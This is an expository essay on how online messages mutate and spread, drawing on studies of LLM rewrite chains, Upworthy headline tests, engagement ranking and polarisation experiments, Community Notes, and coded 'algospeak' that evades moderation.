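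In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 steps. At each step, they told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. They repeated each chain 100 times. A 195-word news story about library renovations shrank to about 50 words and kept about 9 of its 26 marked details, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedges and quotations mostly vanished within a few steps. In another test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain and scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4. Emotional language became milder, especially language expressing morally charged negative emotion. People who read the final versions rated them more credible than the originals but remembered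 fewer facts.

A model that kept threats in 2023 and a model that muted emotion in 2026 do not necessarily contradict each other, because a summary can mention a threat, such as a sprained ankle, without conveying alarm. The models and instructions also differed, and *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites work by Tacheny in which the prompt determined whether repeated rewriting settled down or kept producing new material.

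The chains all tend to converge. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) reports that texts drift towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, with a stronger pull on toxicity than on length. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), if a model always picks the most probable next word, its rewrites typically end in a fixed text or a short cycle. Convergence also occurs across generations of models. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), language models trained on the output of earlier models moved towards a common style, and an estimate from the trend put them 95 percent of the way there by generation 17. Filtering the training text for quality halved the rate of convergence, so selection can slow convergence as well as speed it up.

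### Do people copy messages or rebuild them?

The French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber used this kind of convergence to object to memetics, the study of memes as replicators. He argued that people infer what somebody meant from what they hear, then build their own version using what they already know and care about, so they rarely copy ideas. Because human minds have a lot in common, these versions drift towards the same forms, which Sperber's followers call cultural attractors. The approach is known as cultural attraction theory.

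Imagine that ten residents read a long planning notice about the incinerator. Its fourth paragraph mentions a primary school. When asked about the notice later, most say "they're putting it next to the school". They agree because each found the same detail worth repeating, not because they copied each other or because one version outcompeted the rest. In the Price equation, this is change during copying, not selection.

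Sperber's objection is much weaker for posts that people pass on without retelling them, because a repost copies a message exactly, with no memory involved. Even on Facebook before the share button, nearly nine in ten copies of the health care meme were exact. At that rate, about 31 percent of chains of copies would still be unchanged after ten steps. A typical change, such as adding "thinks that", left most of the text unchanged. The copies therefore resembled their parents, as selection requires.

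The difference also limits how far results from transmission chains apply to feeds, because somebody who shares a post doesn't have to remember it. In *Digital Culture*, Acerbi describes an experiment that directly compared retelling with online sharing. Negative content had an advantage in both, but the results for threats and disgust were less conclusive. He suggests that such preferences may be stronger when people have to memorise and repeat a message.

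Acerbi (2026), in *The cultural ecology of social media*, accepts that digital copying is almost free of errors but argues that this explains very little, because if every post is equally easy to copy, ease of copying can't explain why people pass on one post and ignore another. He also stresses how much people transform what they find, as with the "Distracted Boyfriend" photograph, which lasted because anyone could write new captions for it. Adamic and colleagues call the 11 percent mutation rate in their Facebook data "modest", but Acerbi calls it "extremely high" because he is comparing it with perfect digital copying. Some memes in the Facebook data changed in more than half of all copies.

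Acerbi's argument counts against explaining a meme's success by how accurately it is copied. It is a weaker objection to the claim that messages undergo selection, because when copying takes no effort, people's choices determine which messages spread, and those choices can favour some wordings over others.

### Why people post at all

Baumard and André (2025) propose a more radical alternative, which Acerbi applies to social media. They borrow from behavioural ecology, which explains what animals do by the advantages and disadvantages of doing it in their surroundings. On this view, people produce and pass on whatever serves their goals in their situation, such as looking competent or showing loyalty to a group, and culture is not a separate system of inheritance. A parent may post about the incinerator and the school to show other parents that somebody is keeping watch. Many parents have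 that goal, so many similar posts appear, whether or not anyone copied them.

This account fits Bright's (2016) finding of no positive correlation between the kinds of story people read on the BBC's website and the kinds they shared. People read most about accidents and disasters, but shared most about social welfare and about science and technology, which make the sharer look serious. If people simply shared what interested them, we would expect them to share the kinds of story they read most.

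The ecological and evolutionary views overlap more than they appear to in the dispute. Acerbi cites evidence that people adjust their posting to the likes they receive. A user who tries several angles and repeats the one that got likes varies and selects messages without copying anyone else.

Tracing posts to their sources can help separate the two views. If shared goals explain the resemblance, many similar posts should come from people who had never seen an earlier one. In the Facebook data, one meme asked users to add their place of birth, and people from the same city independently produced identical posts. The "won't copy this" taunt looks more like inheritance, because in 102 of the 144 memes, the person who introduced it had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had. The phrase was common, so some of those links may be coincidence. Acerbi suggests a different test, comparing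 accounts that earn money from their posts with accounts that don't. The earners have more reason to follow the engagement figures, so their posts should change faster when the figures do.

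## Which framings does engagement favour, and does that change opinions?

The cleanest evidence on which framings draw reactions comes from A/B tests of headlines. The news website Upworthy, which at its peak reached more people than the *New York Times*, ran more than 32,000 of these tests to find headlines that people would click. In this example of the campaign loop, editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising few. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the records, thinks they may be the largest open archive of randomised trials in the social sciences.

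### Which headlines people click

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of the tests, covering about 105,000 variants that Upworthy showed more than 370 million times. Many tests varied only the picture, so the main results come from the 12,448 tests that compared different headlines for the same story. The researchers used a standard word list to count negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent. Each positive word lowered it by 1 percent, even though Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news.

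These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of only 1.39 percent, so a 2.3 percent increase raises it to about 1.42 percent, or three more clicks for every 10,000 showings. The average headline in these tests was shown about 3,800 times. If two headlines shown that often differ only by one negative word, the more negative one will get more clicks about 55 percent of the time. An editor would need to show each headline roughly two million times to detect the difference reliably. Chance therefore decides most single tests, and the advantage becomes visible only over thousands of them. Even if a feed turned the whole 2.3 percent into a fitness advantage, a hundredfold difference in reach would take about 200 rounds.

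Click-through rates can differ far more than that between whole headlines. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click-through rate of 0.92 percent, compared with 0.21 percent for one that asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes. The first is more negative, but it also gives a much better idea of what the story is about. The tests support the selection claim, since readers clicked on some wordings more than others, but emotional vocabulary seems to explain only a small part of why some headlines get more clicks.

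Different emotions also had different effects. The table shows how the odds of a click change when a headline has one standard deviation more of a feature. A standard deviation measures how far headlines typically differ from the average.

| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Greater length | +4% |
| Negative words | +1.5% |
| Words expressing sadness | +0.7% |
| Words expressing anger | No clear effect |
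| Words expressing fear | −0.7% |
| Positive words | −0.8% |
| Words expressing joy | −0.9% |
| Moral words | −2.4% |

Robertson and colleagues found that fear words reduced clicks, although they had expected both fear and anger to attract them. The result for anger was inconclusive. But counting words is a crude way to measure framing. For example, the incinerator post about the school frames the plan as a threat without using a word like "afraid" or "danger".

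Earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share with their reputation in mind, an explanation that would also fit the BBC data. A feed that weights reposts heavily may therefore favour different framings from one that weights clicks heavily.

Writers' taste is an unreliable guide to what readers will choose. Researchers who analysed more than 31,000 tests from the *Washington Post* and Upworthy report in Nieman Lab (2024) that readers clicked on simple headlines more than complex ones. Journalists did not share this preference. In Simonton's terms, *v* was low, and testing helps most when *v* is low.

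The framings that get the most clicks can also change over time. Stories that Upworthy published later in the period got fewer clicks, and the drop was much larger than the effect of any kind of word in the table. Robertson and colleagues think the site's style worked best while it was new to readers. If so, readers developed some resistance to it, although a change in Upworthy's audience could also explain the drop.

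The archive has one known flaw. Between late June 2013 and early January 2014, a caching fault probably made the website show everyone the same headline for a while and then switch to the next, so visitors did not get headlines at random. According to Matias, this may have affected 22 percent of the tests. When Robertson's team left those tests out, their results were nearly identical.

### Why a feed might favour outrage

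Upworthy's tests recorded only clicks on one publisher's headlines, whereas feeds mix posts from friends, politicians and strangers and record many kinds of reaction. The social psychologist William Brady and colleagues have proposed an account of what rises in feeds. In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady explains that people are especially inclined to learn from prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional information, which the researchers shorten to PRIME.

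These inclinations were useful for most of human history. Copying successful people is an efficient way to learn, and a community that notices people breaking its moral rules can punish them and keep cooperating. People react to PRIME posts, so engagement ranking shows more of them. But people can fake prestige online, and a feed full of moral condemnation produces conflict more than cooperation. Users who mostly see the more extreme members of each party may also overestimate how far apart the parties are.

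The evidence for this account is uneven. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents drew more engagement, but its data are correlational and can't show how much of the effect came from the ranking and how much from users. Attempts to replicate earlier findings on moral and emotional posts have had mixed results. In the Upworthy tests, moral words lowered clicks by more than any other kind of word in the table. Perhaps people avoid moral lectures when choosing what to read but find it hard not to reply to them, though click data alone can't establish this.

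Brady and colleagues also found that users learn from likes and shares to express more outrage, so engagement affects how people write as well as which messages spread. Suppose a resident posts one calm message about lorries driving to the incinerator, and another accusing the council of not caring whether children can breathe. The first gets two likes and the second gets forty. The resident's next post, about bin collections, may well be an accusation too, because the likes reinforced a way of writing rather than one particular message. A researcher who traced posts to their sources might conclude that this resident simply likes to exaggerate, and miss that the reactions encouraged it.

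This learning also makes the influence of ranking harder to measure. Once authors have learned to write with more outrage, their posts also reach people who use chronological feeds, so comparing ranked and chronological feeds will miss that part of the effect.

### Angrier posts than users say they want

Emotional posts might do well on a platform just because users choose to follow emotional people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated the effect of this choice from the effect of the ranking by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from followed accounts and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown.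 Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). A language model's ratings of the tweets' content showed a similar pattern, so the differences don't come only from how partisans interpret each other's tweets.

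The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted, at least in politics.

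Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed by selecting, from about twenty tweets per participant, the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. However, attacks on the other side remained about as common. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, which participants seem to have minded more.

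The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study covers only about two weeks. It also compares different tweets by different people, whereas the Upworthy tests compare headlines for the same story. The study is good evidence that the ranking favoured angry posts, but weaker evidence that an angrier version of a given message would have ranked higher.

Replies may be one reason the ranking departs from what people say they want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They asked the users which values mattered to them, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the ranking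 promoted correlated slightly negatively with the users' own, at −0.15. The ranking favoured posts that expressed obedience to rules, tradition or the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring for others.

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values, probably because people often reply to argue. But X's ranking weights replies far more heavily than likes, by up to 27 to one in code from 2023. A resident who argues with every post in favour of the incinerator may therefore see more of them and argue more.

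The ranking was further from Democrats' values than from Republicans', and in a repeat of the study it was very slightly aligned with Republicans' values. Epstein and colleagues think the loop of replies could explain this gap too, since X has many conservative posts for Democrats to argue with. They have not run a causal test of the loop. Their data on individual reactions come from only 149 people, and replies made up less than 7 percent of those reactions.

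### Does ranking change what people think?

If a tweet makes somebody feel worse about the other party, the effect may be gone a week later. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that tested for lasting changes during the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move a random group of consenting users from ranked to chronological feeds. The study had 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The academics had the final say over what they published.

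The switch led people to spend much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer posts with uncivil language. Yet after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on issues, or in affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

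Two related experiments on Facebook also found no change in attitudes. One removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw far less political news and knew less about the news by the end. The other, described in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by a third.

The ranked feed shown to the comparison group in the 2020 experiment changed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, many aimed at misinformation. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy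 sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent over an overlapping period, so the emergency changes may account for much of the difference between the two feeds. This criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and it affects the result on opinions only if Facebook's normal feed would have persuaded people more than the emergency one did.

A small effect in such an experiment is also compatible with a larger one across society. Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the Meta experiments put the effect on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But the experiments changed each participant's feed only for a short time, and the participant's friends and family kept theirs. Cunningham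 roughly estimates that the total effect of social media would be 10 or 20 times what the experiments could measure. The total would then be at most 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or about a quarter to a half of the growth.

Cunningham goes further and calls the results consistent with social media having caused all of the growth in polarisation, which the multipliers alone don't support. But Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of it. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access.

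*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that did find a change in opinions. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final sample had 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, which let the researchers test switching the ranking on as well as off.

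Among about 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

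The accounts that people followed may explain why turning the ranked feed on had an effect but turning it off did not. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained more posts by political activists, more conservative posts, and less than half as many posts by news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched back. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the chronological feeds of people who had switched now contained about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the ranked feed had already followed accounts it encouraged them to follow, and turning it off did not undo this.

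| | Facebook and Instagram | X |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Autumn 2020, around an election | Summer 2023 |
| Length | Three months | About seven weeks |
| Participants | 23,000 and 21,000 | 4,965 |
| Switch tested | Ranking off | Ranking off and ranking on |
| Main opinions measured | Polarisation, political knowledge | Policy priorities, current events, partisanship, affective polarisation |
| Result | No significant change | Switching on moved views on policy and current events to the right; no other change in opinions |

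Length doesn't explain the difference, because the experiment that found an effect was the shorter one. Whether the ranking was switched on or off is a better explanation, since switching it off didn't change political attitudes on any of the three platforms. The choice of outcome also matters, as people probably revise their opinions about this month's news more easily than their loyalty to a party. Party loyalty and some other attitudes seem hard to move over a few weeks, but feelings towards the other party can shift when researchers redesign the ranking. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such a shift in ten days on X.

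The platforms differ too. X's ranking promoted conservative posts to users of both parties, whereas a feed that promoted both sides could push different users in opposite directions and leave the average opinion unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, so engagement alone may not explain why X's feed favoured conservative posts.

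An important weakness of the finding on X is that the researchers randomly assigned people's new feed but not their previous one. The ranked feed was the default, so most people on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it. They were also older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey missed. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the shift, although the sample is too small to be sure.

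Research on TikTok has so far produced more evidence about exposure than about opinions. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with test accounts primed with either Democratic or Republican videos. They found systematic differences in how much partisan material TikTok then recommended to the two groups. Test accounts have no opinions to change, so the experiments can't show whether the recommendations persuaded anyone.

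The experiment on X shows that a ranked feed can change some opinions, but not that the ranking had found more persuasive wordings. Participants saw more conservative posts, more posts from activists and fewer news reports at the same time. The number of posts from one side could have shifted their views even if each post was no more convincing than the one it replaced. To test whether ranking finds more persuasive wordings, researchers would have to show some people the variant of a message that got the most engagement, show others a variant that got less, and then ask both groups what they believe.

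## How do some framings survive resistance?

A message can fail at several points before it changes a reader's mind. People may scroll past it, disbelieve it or think of a counter-argument. They may push back because they feel pressured, which psychologists call reactance, or discount the message because they recognise a sales attempt. Other users may attach a public correction, and moderators may remove the post. Each obstacle filters out some variants, and a variant that gets past one may fail at another.

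Suppose 5 percent of the people who see a calm post about the incinerator stop to read it, and it persuades 40 percent of those readers. An alarming version makes 20 percent stop but persuades only 15 percent of them. The calm post therefore persuades 2 percent of the people who see it and the alarming post 3 percent, even though the alarming post persuades a much smaller share of its readers. Disbelief does even less to prevent sharing, because people pass on posts they don't believe.

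### What gets past disbelief

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers examined between January 2019 and April 2024. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30 percent. Claims distorted information much more often than they invented it. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabrication and appeals to fear in all 15 of the most common languages.

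This catalogue does not establish which traits help a falsehood survive, because it has no comparison group of false claims that nobody noticed. Fact-checkers mostly look at claims that have already attracted some notice. If 65 percent of the unnoticed claims also appealed to authority, the appeal would give no advantage.

The same researchers asked 749 American adults how believable they found a mix of true claims and false ones written by a language model. Without training, participants rated a true claim above a false one about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People therefore disbelieve many false claims, but far from all of them.

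### Why hostile replies can help a post

A reader who disbelieves a post may reply to say so, and an engagement ranker can count that reply in the post's favour. Under X's weights of August 2026, a predicted like counted 0.5 and a predicted reply 5. Suppose a supporter of the incinerator campaign has a 10 percent chance of liking the school post and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it. The post then scores 0.050 + 0.025 = 0.075 points for the supporter. An opponent has no chance of liking the post but a 3 percent chance of replying to call it scaremongering, which gives 0.150 points, twice as many as for the supporter.

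Opponents can also dismiss a post without arguing. A predicted tap on "not interested" counted −43.2, so a 0.35 percent chance of one would cancel the opponent's 0.150 points. Under these weights, and leaving aside reports and other reactions, hostile readers help a post only if they are more than about 8.6 times as likely to reply as to mark it "not interested" (43.2 ÷ 5).

*The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is an early account of how controversy spreads a cause while reducing support for it. In one of its examples, the animal rights group PETA offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they stopped eating meat. Widespread condemnation made the offer well known, while Vegan Outreach, which Alexander considers a far more responsible charity, remained obscure. Alexander argues that PETA's stunts make people talk about animals but also make some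 want to eat more meat out of spite. The New Statesman reprinted the essay in 2015 as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics*.

The title refers to a parasite that lives in both cats and rats and makes infected rats easier for cats to catch. Alexander compares this with a quarrel that spreads through two hostile groups, where each side's version provokes the other into spreading its own. Tumblr made this especially easy because users who wanted to object to a post had to repost the whole post to their own followers.

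Alexander's evidence consists mostly of cases chosen after the event, such as two police killings in 2014. Among white Americans with an opinion, 73 percent sided with the officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, while 63 percent sided with Eric Garner, whom an officer choked in New York. Brown's case was more divisive, and it dominated the news for months although Garner had died first. Alexander's conclusion that only controversial things spread is too strong. The Facebook post about health care, for example, spread widely among people who agreed with it.

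Later research supports the idea that opponents engage, but not in every setting. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research by Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz on Twitter, on Facebook and in online experiments. People were more likely to react to political content they disagreed with than to content they agreed with, which the researchers call the confrontation effect. According to PsyPost, posts about fighting for a cause also drew more engagement from opponents than informational posts did. But Yu, Gil-López and colleagues found more agreeing than disagreeing replies in a sample of 4,153 tweets from Spanish users. In their experiment with 424 Americans, rudeness made people less likely to comment on posts they agreed with and had no overall effect on whether they commented on posts they disagreed with. A rude variant could therefore lose friendly comments without gaining hostile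 ones.

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested both halves of the trade-off. In spring 2025 they worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to show environmental justice ads to about a million Facebook users. Everybody saw the same image and text. The researchers displayed two supportive comments, two opposing comments, one of each, or none below the ad. The comments came from real users, and software hid any new ones.

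Facebook users can see how many comments an ad has, but they must open it to read them. In one experiment, having comments raised the share of people who opened the ad from about 0.25 to 0.30 percent, whichever side the comments took. Compared with no comments, opposing comments then raised reactions, further comments and shares by about 43 percent, and clicks on the link by 15 percent. Supportive comments had little effect on either. The researchers set up the campaign so that Facebook's software would not favour the version that drew the most engagement. In an ordinary ranked feed, the extra reactions would probably also have led Facebook to show the ad to more people.

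In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people view the organisation and its cause less favourably and reduced their donations to it by 7.2 percent. If 15 percent more people visited the website and each gave 7.2 percent less, the organisation would still collect about 7 percent more. But people who arrive because of a quarrel may be less generous than other visitors, and people who never click can also read the objections.

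These results support Alexander's trade-off but not the explanation that people react out of spite. Readers moved towards the commenters' position, which they could do without feeling pressured by the post. Counter-arguments don't explain the shift well either, because most comments stated a position without giving reasons. Seeing that other people disagreed may have been enough to change readers' views.

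As evidence of spite, Alexander cites a poll in which the share of white Americans who were confident that police treated the races equally rose from 35 to 52 percent during the Ferguson controversy. Alexander concedes that the question's wording may explain the rise. An informational variant presumably provokes less reactance than a combative one, but Mochon and Schwartz's findings suggest that it also gets fewer reactions from opponents, so it may fail because few people notice it.

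### Can people learn to recognise manipulation?

Readers can discount a message when they see what its author is trying to do. A variant avoids this if it resembles an ordinary person's post or uses a technique readers haven't learned to spot. Readers may learn to spot techniques through experience, which could be one reason Upworthy's headlines lost clicks as its style became familiar. Psychologists have tried to speed up this learning with inoculation, which warns people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it.

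Critics of inoculation argue that it may only make people more suspicious. Suppose somebody rates true claims at 5 out of 7 for believability and false claims at 3. If training lowers the ratings to 4 and 2, the person finds false claims less believable but is no better at telling them from true ones. Researchers call the gap between the two ratings discernment, and it is still 2 points.

Guo and colleagues report that inoculation has improved discernment in some evaluations but not in others. A reanalysis of games that teach manipulation techniques found that they made players more sceptical without improving their discernment. Training against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when researchers combined it with a reminder to think about accuracy.

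In their own experiment, some participants learned about 13 groups of persuasion strategies, practised on three claims, and were reminded that a persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points larger on the seven-point scale than among untrained participants (0.15 standard deviations), a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The gain was 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) but only 0.04 on familiar ones.

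Participants did not become more cynical. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, including one that learned the strategies without the reminder. The reminder mattered more when the researchers gave the same material to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims the model reported knowing nothing about, learning the strategies alone lowered its ratings of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82, but not its ratings of false ones. With the reminder, its ratings became better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Suspicion is therefore a risk of this kind of training, though it did not appear in the human participants.

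When trained people explained their ratings of false claims, they named a strategy from the training only 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for untrained people. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), citing Maertens and colleagues (2025), says that inoculation can also weaken as people forget it, unless it is repeated. A variant that uses a familiar trick may therefore do well again a few months later, and one that uses a trick nobody taught may never face this resistance.

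### Corrections that arrive late

X's Community Notes are the best-studied form of public correction in a feed. Volunteers propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with posts that had no visible note but whose engagement had followed a similar path until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the note cut new reposts by 46.1 percent, new likes by 44.1 percent, new replies by 21.9 percent and new views by 13.5 percent. Because much of the engagement came before the note, reposts over the posts' whole lives fell by only 11.6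 percent and views by 5.5 percent.

The table divides the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear.

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Half of the notes took about 23 hours or more to appear. Those that took more than 47 hours were followed by 27 percent more new replies and 13.6 percent more new views than the researchers expected without a note. A late correction may therefore draw attention to a post that people had stopped noticing. Posts with slow notes may differ from the rest in other ways, though, so delay may not explain the whole pattern.

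Other estimates of the effect vary because researchers ask different questions. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski et al., 2024) found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted them. But *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that when Twitter extended the programme worldwide, engagement fell in parallel for misleading and accurate tweets that volunteers had checked. If notes are late and rare, they can work well on the posts that receive them while the programme as a whole does little. Some users may even benefit from receiving a note, since *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a study in which users gained followers and likes after one of their posts received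 one.

Notes on health posts are still uncommon and slow to appear. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median wait of 6 to 7 hours for someone to propose a note, then another 6 to 7 hours for raters to reach a verdict. Only 10.1 percent of the proposed notes received a "helpful" rating.

Since September 2025, X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI systems propose them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers have helped to raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 percent. How quickly a note appears depends partly on when the post reaches the AI writers. Posts on the broadest list available to them, which requires only weak signs that users doubt a post, have a median age of about three hours. The median is about ten hours on the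 narrowest list, where users have asked for a note more strongly.

More Community Notes have not closed the gap in coverage. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined posts on X that made false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections. In October, 93.1 percent of them had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard chose the posts, so the figure may not hold for all false posts.

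Community Notes tends to miss variants that spread within hours and claims on which raters split along party lines. It also does little against posts that mislead by emphasizing accurate facts. If the incinerator will stand 400 metres from a school, a volunteer can add context about emissions but has no error to correct. X now automatically copies notes to other posts with the same image or link, but a reworded claim that uses neither can start spreading again without a note.

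### Moderation and coded language

Moderation can stop a post completely, which gives people a strong reason to alter it. In 2012 Instagram banned or restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began to spell them differently. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 17 of these tags and found that people came to use the altered tags more often than the originals, as reported in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts with altered tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

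Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, followed the altered spellings through 2.4 million posts up to November 2014. About 51 percent of the posts contained an altered tag and none of the originals. The spellings moved further from the originals over time. Newcomers drove this change, particularly those who would stay for a long time, and posts with more heavily altered tags received more likes. In a comparison with Twitter posts from the same period, where Instagram's ban did not apply, the altered spellings grew rapidly only on Instagram. This suggests that they were a response to the ban and not a general fashion. The additional likes for heavily altered tags suggest that the spellings also became a way to show membership.

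Bans do not always backfire. After Reddit closed several hate-based communities in 2015, members who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent, according to research cited in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*. Reddit removed the places where these people met, whereas Instagram blocked particular words and left the community largely intact.

Researchers use the term "algospeak" for wording altered so that people will understand it but automated moderation will not. These two aims conflict. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) made 700 altered versions of 20 false sentences about COVID-19. They asked seven language models to judge whether each version contained misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the original words. In their detailed results, which are from GPT-4o-mini, the changes that hid a sentence most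 effectively were also among the hardest to decode, while milder changes stayed readable but rarely escaped detection.

Language models replaced human readers here, and people who share a background can probably decode more messages than the models did. Coded variants would therefore spread more easily inside a close-knit group than outside it. In replicator equation terms, moderation can raise a coded variant's share of a conversation while reducing its total audience.

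Outsiders may still come across coded posts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found that altered tags about eating disorders on TikTok often appeared beside mainstream and recovery tags, so people looking for help could find harmful material. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a further shift from text to images and sounds that only members recognise. Filters for banned words cannot catch these.

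### Selected, redesigned or unopposed

People can find out what a platform bans and rewrite their posts on purpose, as the Russian influence operation Doppelganger has done with its methods. Viruses escape immunity differently, because their mutations arise whether or not they would help, and immunity then favours the variants it fails to recognise. Many other messages survive because nobody tried to stop them. Deliberate rewriting, selection among undirected changes and a lack of resistance predict different patterns.

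| Why the variant survived | When it first appeared | Where it gains ground |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before the resistance began | Mainly where there is resistance |
| Deliberate redesign | After the resistance began | Mainly where there is resistance |
| No resistance | At any time | Wherever nobody opposes it |

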